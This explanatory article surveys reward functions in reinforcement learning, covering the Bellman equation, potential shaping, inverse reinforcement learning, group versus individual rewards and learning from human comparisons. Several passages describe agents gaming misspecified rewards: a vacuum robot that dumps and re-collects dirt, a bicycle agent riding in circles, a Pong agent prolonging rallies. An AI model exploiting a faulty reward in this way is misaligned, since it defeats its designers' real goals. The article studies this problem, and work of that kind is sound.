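# Learning Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning, and Choosing Between Individual and Group Rewards

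## Rewards, policies and teams of learning agents

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. A human designer usually writes the rule that produces these numbers, called the reward function. This is easy for chess, where the reward can be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For driving considerately or keeping a house tidy, nobody has a rule that works nearly as well. One line of research therefore studies where a reward function could come from if the designer can't write it down. When several agents work side by side, another question is whether each should receive a reward for its own part or all should receive the same reward for the group's result.

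### One agent: values and the Bellman equation

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it with five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. R can assign a number to a state, a state-action pair, or a transition from one state to the next.

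A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the agent's expected return when it starts in that state and follows the policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is its expected return when it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. From here on, V and Q mean the values under an optimal policy unless stated otherwise.

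These values obey a recursive relation, the Bellman equation. The value of a state equals the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads, provided the agent picks the best action:

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

A robot vacuum cleaner works in a room that is either clean or dirty. When the room is dirty, the robot can suck up the dirt, which makes the room clean, or wait. When the room is clean, it can wait, or it can dump its dustbag on the floor, which makes the room dirty. The reward is 1 for every step that begins with a clean floor and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

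Suppose the robot sucks when the room is dirty and waits when it is clean. Then V(clean) = 1 + 0.9 × V(clean), which gives V(clean) = 10, and V(dirty) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. This policy is optimal because the other action in each state has a lower value. Dumping in the clean room gives 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, which is less than 10, and waiting in the dirty room gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is less than 9.

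T accounts for chance in the outcomes of actions. If suction worked only 80% of the time, the equation for the dirty room would become V(dirty) = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V(dirty)), and the value would drop from 9 to about 8.78. Algebra is enough here because the transition probabilities are known, but a reinforcement learning agent typically doesn't know them and has to learn from experience.

### Where hand-written rewards go wrong

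In a footnote to their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) warned against measuring a vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it cleans up, because a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from a later edition, the agent instead cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor and cleans it up again. Both versions use the term "performance measure". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, restates the case as a faulty reward function. The restated case fits the two-state room exactly, with everything as before except that the robot now receives a reward of 1 each time it sucks up dirt and 0 otherwise.

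| Room now | Action | Room next | Q, reward for a clean floor | Q, reward for dirt collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dirty | suck | clean | **9.00** | **5.26** |
| dirty | wait | dirty | 8.10 | 4.74 |
| clean | wait | clean | **10.00** | 4.26 |
| clean | dump | dirty | 9.10 | **4.74** |

The bold figures mark the best action in each state. Both rewards make the same action best in the dirty room, but in the clean room the second reward makes dumping best, so its optimal policy is to dump and suck forever. The robot is working correctly, and a better learning algorithm would only find this loop sooner. Under the clean-floor reward, starting from the dirty room, the loop is worth 4.74 and the sensible policy is worth 9.

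The textbook advises rewarding what one wants in the environment (a clean floor) rather than how one thinks the agent should behave (collecting dirt). This advice is sound but of limited help to the designer. According to the 1995 footnote, the cleanliness of a floor is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt. Even a measure of average cleanliness may not distinguish a machine that does a mediocre job all day from one that cleans energetically between long breaks.

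Most tasks also involve several goals. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging into congested freeway traffic. A designer might give a reward of +1 whenever an action brings the car's speed closer to its neighbour's, and −1 whenever it does the reverse. This captures one aspect of a good merge but leaves out the distance to the cars in front and behind. Each further aspect needs its own term and weight, and the designer finds the weights mostly by trial and error.

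### Potential shaping

Designers may also change a reward to speed up learning. An agent that receives nothing until it reaches a distant goal may wander for a very long time before it learns anything, so designers may add small bonuses for progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can fail in the same way as the reward for dirt. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of an agent learning to ride a bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

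Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper those slides present, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a class of bonuses that can never do this. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. For every move from s to s′, add to the reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping, and it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The reason is that the additions cancel along any path. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent has no influence over where it started. In terms of action values, shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action alike, so the ranking of the actions in each state stays as it was. (Without discounting, the result needs a final state that the agent is sure to reach, with potential zero.)

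In the vacuum example with the clean-floor reward, setting Φ(clean) = 2 and Φ(dirty) = 0 adds a bonus of 1.8 for sucking up the dirt, a penalty of 2 for dumping it, and a penalty of 0.2 for waiting in a clean room. The action values in the clean room fall from 10 and 9.1 to 8 and 7.1, those in the dirty room do not change, and the optimal policy stays the same. Removing the two penalties but keeping the bonus makes the loop of dumping and sucking worth about 13.8 from a clean start, compared with 10 for leaving the floor alone.

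Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of addition may produce suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment. In this room, an uncharged bonus below 1 for sucking would do no harm, because the loop would still yield less reward than a clean floor. But the designer would lose the guarantee that optimal policies are preserved in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the 1999 result by characterising the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

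The best potential for fast learning is the value function itself. With Φ(clean) = 10 and Φ(dirty) = 9, each right action in the example earns exactly 0 and each wrong one −0.9, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would behave optimally. If the value function were already known, there would be no need to train an agent, so Ng and colleagues used rough estimates of it in grid worlds, such as the distance to the goal adjusted for moves that fail. They report substantial reductions in learning time. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that starting the agent's estimates of Q from the potential gives the same advantage.

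### Reading the reward from behaviour

Shaping helps an agent pursue a correct reward, but it doesn't help a designer work out what that reward is. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, proposed the research problem of inferring someone's reward function from their observed behaviour. This problem and the methods for solving it are called inverse reinforcement learning. Arora and Doshi, who credit Russell with introducing it, report two of his reasons. The first is that it might provide computational models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are difficult to specify by hand. The second is that a reward function transfers better than a policy, because a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless while the goal stays the same.

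Any such inference needs an assumption about how the behaviour came about. The simplest is that the person acts optimally, but it is brittle. If someone once leaves a dirty floor alone, perfect optimality rules out the clean-floor reward altogether, however often they cleaned before. A common replacement is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person chooses options with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

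P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions available in s. The parameter β ≥ 0 measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfect optimality. In the dirty room the two action values are 9 and 8.1, so a Boltzmann-rational cleaner sucks up the dirt 71% of the time with β = 1 and almost 99% of the time with β = 5. One lapse is then weak evidence against the clean-floor reward and no longer refutes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the same assumption can apply to whole trajectories if we take the exponential of a trajectory's total value.

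The formula depends only on the differences between action values within a state. Potential shaping does not change those differences, which limits what an observer can learn about a reward from behaviour.

### Several agents

With more than one agent, the next state depends on all of their actions. The model replaces the single action with a joint action, which lists one action for each agent, and the transition function becomes T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ). Each agent i has its own policy and may have its own reward function Rᵢ, which can depend on everyone's actions. Game theorists call this model a Markov game.

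A team problem has one objective, and the best joint policy is the one that scores highest on it. Suppose two robots are cleaning a flat with two dirty rooms. Room A holds 3 units of dirt and room B holds 1, each robot can visit one room, and the objective is the total amount of dirt removed. The robots remove 4 units if they split up, 3 if both go to A, and 1 if both go to B. Two joint actions remove 4 units, so the robots still have to settle which of them goes to which room.

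Larger teams are much harder to plan for, especially when each agent sees only part of the situation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2000 proof by Bernstein and others that finding an optimal joint policy in that case is NEXP-complete in general. In practice, the running time of general-purpose algorithms grows doubly exponentially.

A team with one objective need not give every member the same reward. Suppose the designer of the two robots rewards each for the dirt it collects, and two robots in the same room share the dirt equally. A robot that goes to A then receives 3 if the other is in B and 1.5 if the other is also in A. A robot that goes to B never receives more than 1. Both robots therefore go to A, and the group removes 3 units of dirt when it could have removed 4. If each robot instead receives the group's total, a robot that expects the other in A does better by going to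 B. The drawback of this shared reward is that a robot receives the same number regardless of its own contribution. In a group of fifty, that number carries very little information about what any one robot should change. Working out who was responsible for a result is known as credit assignment.

Conflict can also come from the parties themselves, as in a mixed-motive game, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Suppose the two robots belong to neighbours who share a hallway. A robot that cleans the hallway gives each household a benefit of 2 but causes its own household a loss of 3 from battery wear. If both clean, each household gains 1. If neither cleans, each gets 0. If only one cleans, its owner loses 1 and the neighbour gains 2. A robot that serves only its own household therefore does better by staying on its charger, whatever the other robot does. If both robots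 do this, the hallway stays dirty, although both neighbours would prefer it clean.

Rewarding each robot with the sum of the two households' results would reverse this. The sum is 2 if both clean, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does, so cleaning is the better choice for each robot whatever the other does. A landlord who owned both robots could set their rewards this way. Two neighbours with one robot each would have to agree to it, and each would gain by secretly switching their own robot back to its own household's result.

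## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

People can often do a task well without being able to write down its reward function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) say they can drive competently but are not confident of the right reward weights for driving. People also teach driving by demonstrating it rather than by listing weights. On this view, a competent person's behaviour is the best available evidence of the goal, because each action reflects a trade-off that the person may be unable to put into numbers.

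Demonstrations can also be easy to collect. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that car makers can learn from the way their customers drive. Arora and Doshi describe an early success in helicopter flight. Researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.

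Inferring a reward is difficult because many rewards fit the same demonstration. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose among those rewards and how they treat an imperfect demonstrator.

### The rewards that make a policy optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) starts with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the expert's whole policy and how the environment works, and assumes that the policy is optimal. The reward depends only on the state, so it can be written as a list R with one number per state. Let P_expert be the table whose row for state s gives the probabilities of the next state when the expert acts, and let P_a be the corresponding table when another action a is taken instead.

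The value of following the expert satisfies V = R + γP_expert V. Solving for V gives

V = (I − γP_expert)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it helps. In any state, the reward for the current step is the same whatever the expert does, so only the value of the next state matters, and the expert's action must lead to at least as much of it as any other. That requires P_expert V ≥ P_a V in every state. Substituting for V gives the condition

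(P_expert − P_a)(I − γP_expert)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same inequality from the Bellman equation. The inequality is linear in R, so a computer can easily check it or optimise over it.

Suppose there are two states, A and B. From A the expert can stay or go to B, and nobody ever leaves B. The expert goes. Then V(B) = R(B)/(1 − γ) and V(A) = R(A) + γR(B)/(1 − γ). The condition at A is V(B) − V(A) ≥ 0, which simplifies to

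R(B) ≥ R(A)

The discount factor no longer appears, and there is nothing to compare at B. So the behaviour is consistent with a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A, with −1 in B and −5 in A, and with 0 in both. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration in any environment.

To get a single answer, Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that most clearly separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. Their method measures the gap in value between the expert's action and the next best one in each state. It then chooses R to maximise the sum of these gaps, minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, while keeping every reward between −R_max and R_max and respecting the condition above. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states. This is a linear programme, which standard software can solve efficiently.

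In the two-state case with R_max = 1, the programme maximises R(B) − R(A) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|). The solution is R(B) = 1 and R(A) = −1 for any λ below 1, and zero in both states for any λ above 1. The expert's behaviour gives the designer no reason to prefer −1 in particular, or to choose one value of λ over another. Ng and Russell call these choices heuristics, which seems right.

An observer rarely has the whole policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that work with human data usually starts from a limited number of recorded trajectories. Ng and Russell's version for this case replaces the list of rewards with a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane. Most later methods kept this idea.

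### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the true reward and asked only for a policy that would score as well on it as the expert. Let φ(s) be a list of k features, each between 0 and 1, and suppose that the true reward is w·φ(s), a weighted sum with unknown weights w. The expected return of a policy π is then

w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

They call μ(π) the policy's feature expectations. It measures how much of each feature the policy accumulates, and it doesn't depend on the weights. If a learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, its return lies within ε of the expert's for any weights w whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The learner can therefore match the expert's performance without knowing the expert's weights.

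The algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, forming a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy in the collection by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

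The vacuum robot from the previous section illustrates this with two features, one for a clean floor at the start of a step and one for sucking up dirt during it. (Features of actions work just as well as features of states.) Starting from a dirty room with γ = 0.9, an expert who cleans up and then waits has feature expectations of 9 and 1. If the first policy in the collection alternates between sucking up dirt and dumping it, its feature expectations are 4.74 and 5.26. The largest margin then comes from weights of 0.71 on a clean floor and −0.71 on sucking up dirt. The best policy for those weights is to clean once and then wait, as the expert does, so the algorithm stops.

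The learned weights produce the right behaviour, but the expert's actual weights were 1 and 0. The difference would matter in a room that gets dirty again after every clean step. Under the learned weights, the net reward for each round of cleaning would be slightly negative, so the robot would leave the dirt alone.

Abbeel and Ng guarantee performance close to the expert's, but state that the method may never recover the expert's reward. The algorithm stops after a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to k/((1 − γ)²ε²), when at least one policy in the collection performs within ε of the expert on the true reward. Nobody knows which policy this is, so the designer can inspect the candidates, or the agent can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations close to the expert's. If the true reward is not quite a weighted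 sum of the features, the performance loss grows only in proportion to the largest approximation error.

They also bounded the number of demonstrations needed. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

For 64 features and γ = 0.99, this formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations for a 95% probability of coming within a tenth of the largest possible return. But in an experiment on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, where the features were 64 regions and 30% of moves did not go as intended, the learner approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. It also needed far fewer than three simpler methods that copied the expert's actions.

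In a second experiment, one of the authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The learner had 15 features for lanes and distances, and its driving looked like the demonstrated style in all five cases. The learned weight on collisions was −0.08 for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one, which shows how completely the method depends on its teacher. This is weaker evidence than the grid experiment because there was no true reward to score the policies against, and a person picked each policy from 30 candidates by inspection.

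### Maximum entropy

Real drivers are inconsistent. A driver might take the motorway on eight trips out of ten and local roads on the other two, all between the same two places. No single route matches this driver's feature expectations, so the learner has to mix routes, and with more than two routes, many mixtures can match them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that feature matching gives no reason to prefer one mixture over another.

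Their answer was to choose the mixture with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread out, so this choice matches the features and adds no further preference between paths. When actions have certain outcomes, the resulting distribution over paths ζ is

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

Here f_ζ is the total of each feature along the path, θ holds the reward weights, and Z(θ) scales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. This is the Boltzmann-rational model applied to whole paths.

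The weights that match the features are also those that make the recorded paths most probable, and the gradient of the log-likelihood is simple:

observed features − features expected under the current weights

With the motorway as the only feature, the driver's observed average is 0.8. At θ = 0 the model predicts 0.5, so the gradient is +0.3 and the weight increases. The weight stops increasing at θ = log 4 ≈ 1.39, where the model also predicts 0.8. When each action has only one possible outcome, the log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum, so following the gradient leads to the best fit.

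Computing the expected features requires a sum over all paths, whose number grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing the paths by using two passes. The backward pass starts from the destination and adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that can follow each action, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The forward pass then uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to every state, beginning from the start.

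The maximum entropy model normalises over whole paths, so it gives equally good routes the same probability wherever the roads fork. Suppose three equally good routes lead from one place to another, and at the first junction the driver can take route 3 or a road that later forks into routes 1 and 2. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies the Boltzmann formula at each junction, using the value of the best continuation, gives route 3 a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each.

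Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, collected over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. The researchers discarded about 30% of some 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They learned one set of weights for all drivers from a fifth of the remaining trips, then used those weights to predict the routes of the other 7,403, given each trip's start and destination.

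| Model | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Same weights, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning, an earlier method, searches for weights that make the demonstrated route score better than all others, and it works poorly when the driving is imperfect and no such weights exist. The maximum entropy model did significantly better than every other method tested on each measure, but most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning weights at all. Modeling whole paths instead of choices at each junction added about two percentage points to the share of well-matched trips. It had a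 larger effect on the probabilities, making a typical trip nearly three times as likely as under the junction model.

Researchers have since applied the approach at a much larger scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that fitted a route reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved global route quality by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust believe it is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning.

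The original formula suits taxi routes because turning left reliably takes the car left. For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues had to use an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour, and it favours gambles. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for certain and another gives 0 or 2 with equal chance. The approximation weights each action by its average exponentiated reward, which is 2.72 for the first and 4.19 for the second, so it predicts the gamble 61% of the time although the expected rewards are equal. Gleave and Toyer trace this bias to the use of the whole trajectory's entropy, which includes randomness in the environment. Ziebart's later version removes the bias by counting only the randomness in the person's choices, called causal entropy. The two versions agree when outcomes are certain.

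### A distribution over rewards

Each of these methods returns one reward, however little data there is. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead assigns a probability to every candidate reward. It starts with a prior, the probabilities before seeing any behaviour, and assumes that the expert is Boltzmann-rational. Each observed choice of action a in state s therefore multiplies the probability of a reward R by a factor proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is computed for that R. Rescaling the resulting probabilities gives the posterior.

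In the two-state case, consider three candidate rewards with equal prior probability: B is better than A by 1, the two are equal (the zero reward), or A is better by 1. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the expert goes to B with probability 71% under the first, 50% under the second and about 0.01% under the third. After one observed trip to B, the first has a probability of 59% and the second 41%. After ten separate runs that all end in B, the first has a probability of 97%. The zero reward still permits this behaviour, but it gives B only a 50% chance in each run, so consistent choices are evidence against it. A noisy model of the expert can therefore use evidence that the condition for optimality leaves out.

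The designer can use the prior to express what they know about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, when most states probably carry negligible reward. When a few states are goals, they suggest a prior with peaks at both ends of the range. They also prove that if the expert's policy is fully known and optimal, Ng and Russell's method amounts to picking the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, so its penalty λ is in effect a prior belief.

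An agent can act on the posterior by planning for the mean reward. The value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward, as V = (I − γP)⁻¹R shows, so a policy's expected value over all the candidate rewards equals its value under their mean.

Computing that mean is hard. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through possible rewards, accepting or rejecting each small step according to how the posterior changes, and averages the rewards it visits. It keeps the current optimal policy and updates it only when a step makes it suboptimal, which avoids planning from scratch. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the walk converges quickly under a uniform prior if the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states. They argue that this hardly restricts the method because the rewards can be scaled up afterwards, but with β fixed, smaller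 rewards also make the expert's choices look more random, so the data affect the posterior less. The proof therefore does not cover large problems where the data are strong evidence about the reward.

In tests on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method came closer than Ng and Russell's to both the true reward and the best achievable value. The demonstrations came from two deliberately imperfect agents, one that had not finished learning and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

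According to Gleave and Toyer, by 2022 researchers had demonstrated Bayesian inference only in relatively simple settings, but had applied maximum-entropy methods to simulated robots with continuous movements. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced another sampler, ValueWalk, and compared it on several control tasks with PolicyWalk and AVRIL, a more scalable Bayesian method.

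### Adversarial training and its instability

Summing over all trajectories is feasible for a road map, but not for a simulated robot with a neural network as the reward. Adversarial methods instead set two parts of the system against each other. One adjusts the reward to make the expert's return exceed the learner's by as much as possible. The other trains the learner on that reward, with an entropy bonus, to close the gap. The process should end when no choice of reward separates the learner's behavior from the expert's. Generative adversarial networks are similar, with one network producing imitations and another learning to detect them.

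Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, attribute unstable training to this structure, which relies on brittle approximations and is very sensitive to its settings. The driver who takes the motorway on 80% of trips can illustrate the instability. Let the reward for the motorway be a number w between −3 and 3. At w = 3, the trained learner takes the motorway 95% of the time, which is more often than the driver does, so the reward that best separates expert from learner is now w = −3. Retrained on that reward, the learner takes the motorway 5% of the time, and the best separating reward jumps back to 3. The process never reaches w = 1.39, where the learner would match the driver's 80%. Practical systems change the reward in smaller steps, but they also train the learner only approximately, so each new reward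 is fitted to a slightly wrong policy.

The alternative is to fit the reward by maximizing a single quantity, the log-likelihood of the expert's behaviour. Building on earlier work, Chen and colleagues use the fact that this equals the expert's return minus the return of the policy that is optimal for the current reward. Both returns use that reward, and the second includes the entropy bonus. A reward therefore fits well when the return of its optimal policy is barely higher than the expert's. For the driver, the log-likelihood per trip is 0.8w − log(1 + exp(w)), which is −0.65 at w = 3 and reaches its maximum of −0.50 at w = 1.39. The jump from w = 3 to w = −3 lowers it to −2.45.

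Several non-adversarial methods already increased this likelihood, explicitly or implicitly. They alternate one round of policy improvement with one small change to the reward, which avoids fully training a new policy each time. Some of them learn action values and leave the reward implicit, which takes less compute but ties the reward to the environment in which the expert acted. Chen and colleagues learn the reward explicitly to avoid this. In either case, a single step could still make the fit worse, because the step size was a matter of judgement.

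Their proposal, Trust Region Reward Optimization, limits each change to the reward. Holding the learner's policy fixed gives an estimate of the new likelihood that is accurate for tiny changes but too high for large ones, because a policy retrained on the new reward would earn more. Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the difference between the old and new rewards. This gives a lower bound that equals the true likelihood at the current reward, so any step that raises the bound also raises the likelihood. They describe this as the first formal guarantee of stability in inverse reinforcement learning.

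The guarantee assumes that the policy for each reward is computed exactly, which is infeasible for a simulated robot. The practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization, trains the policy with a standard reinforcement learning method and replaces the very small steps of the theory with adaptive ones. The guarantee therefore does not cover it, and the evidence for it is experimental. Chen and colleagues report that, on simulated locomotion and robotics benchmarks and a task of modelling real animal behaviour, it matched or beat the leading methods at imitating the expert and recovering the reward, with substantially more stable training and few interactions with the environment. If several rewards explain the expert equally well, however, stable training helps the algorithm reach one of them but gives no reason to think that it is the right one.

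### The same model in economics

Economists had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust survey both fields and show that their standard models give identical predictions, although the two fields explain the apparent randomness in people's choices differently.

In the economists' model the person never makes a mistake. Each time they choose, every action a carries an extra reward ε(a), called a preference shock, which they can see and the observer can't. A driver may know about an errand or a blocked street that is missing from the data. The driver picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the observer sees choices that follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/σ, where σ is the size of the shocks. The value of a state also changes,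 from the value of the best action to

V(s) = σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

The Bellman equation with this value is called the soft Bellman equation. Having more options raises the value, because the person sees the shocks before choosing an action. A choice between two equally good roads is worth 0.69σ more than one road alone. In the example with three routes, this makes the road that later forks more attractive at the first junction. With σ = 1, the driver takes that road two thirds of the time, and each route is again chosen a third of the time.

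Maximum causal entropy gives the same two formulas by adding σ times the entropy of the person's choices to the reward. In the economic model, that term is the average benefit the person gets from the shocks. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour and find hidden information a more natural explanation. Gleave and Toyer interpret the term as a way to model random mistakes.

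Choice data cannot show which interpretation is right, because both give the same predicted probabilities, but the difference matters to anyone using the reward. Our driver took local roads on two trips out of ten. If those choices were mistakes, a route planner that always recommends the motorway improves on the driver. If the driver had information missing from the data, the planner makes those two trips worse.

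The economists also ran into the computational problem early. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm of 1988 tries out reward parameters in an outer loop and solves the soft Bellman equation again for each one, much as adversarial methods retrain a policy for each reward. In 1993 Hotz and Miller avoided the repeated solving by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data. For a reward that is a weighted sum of K known features, they then had to solve only K + 1 systems of linear equations, once. Their estimates are less precise, because errors in the first stage carry over. Aguirregabiria and Mira showed in 2002 that alternating between updating the parameters and updating the choice probabilities, if it converges, gives the same estimates as solving the inner problem fully with the same data on choices. The non-adversarial methods in machine learning have a similar structure.

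Machine learning researchers mostly use the inferred reward to train agents, while economists use it to predict how people would respond to policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Gillingham and colleagues of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world and have varied too little to compare the effects of different rates directly. Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car owners' behaviour under the existing tax to infer their preferences, then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

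## Inferring a reward from comparisons and other human choices

Demonstrations only work for tasks that somebody can perform. Almost anyone can watch a simulated one-legged robot attempt two backflips and pick the better one, even though nobody can demonstrate a backflip by moving the robot's joints. Christiano, Leike and colleagues built a method on such judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Other researchers extended the idea beyond comparisons, because people make many other choices that are also evidence of what they want.

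### From comparisons to a reward model

The usual way to turn comparisons into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards of two short clips of behaviour. The probability that a person prefers the first is

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. Chess ratings work similarly, because the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

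The person picks the better clip, but the reward for each step is unknown, so a reward model, usually a neural network, estimates it. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices probable. The loss for one comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice.

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the vacuum robot 0.2 for each step that begins with a clean floor and 0.5 for each time it sucks up dirt. In one four-step clip, the robot cleans the room and then waits, for a total of 3 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.1. In the other, it sucks up dirt, dumps it, and does both again, for a total of 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.4. The model gives the first clip a 43% chance of being preferred. The person picks the first clip, so the loss is −log 0.43 = 0.85. One gradient step of size 1 raises the clean-floor reward to 0.77 and lowers the reward for sucking up dirt to −0.07.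 This raises the predicted probability of the person's choice to 70% and reduces the loss to 0.36.

Only the difference between the totals matters, so adding a constant to the reward for every step has no effect when the clips are equally long. Christiano and colleagues normalized the learned reward to have a mean of zero. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since a tired person can press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, which limits the influence of any one careless answer.

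### Atari games and backflips

In 2017, reinforcement learning needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could score. Christiano and colleagues reduced the human work by running three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the reward model's output.
2. The system picks pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person.
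3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

They trained several reward models and mostly asked about pairs on which the models disagreed, but on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

To measure success, they first used tasks with a known reward and hid it from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the agent nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward after 700 comparisons. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, the agent learned substantially on most games but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, it beat the same kind of agent trained on the real score because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, which acted as reward shaping. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, so small differences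 between games mean little.

They then taught behaviours for which no reward existed. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the one-legged robot learned to do backflips repeatedly and land upright each time. But the researchers gave this feedback themselves and judged the result by watching it, whereas contractors had supplied most of the comparisons for the earlier robotics tasks.

The timing of the comparisons mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, which did not cover situations the agent reached later.

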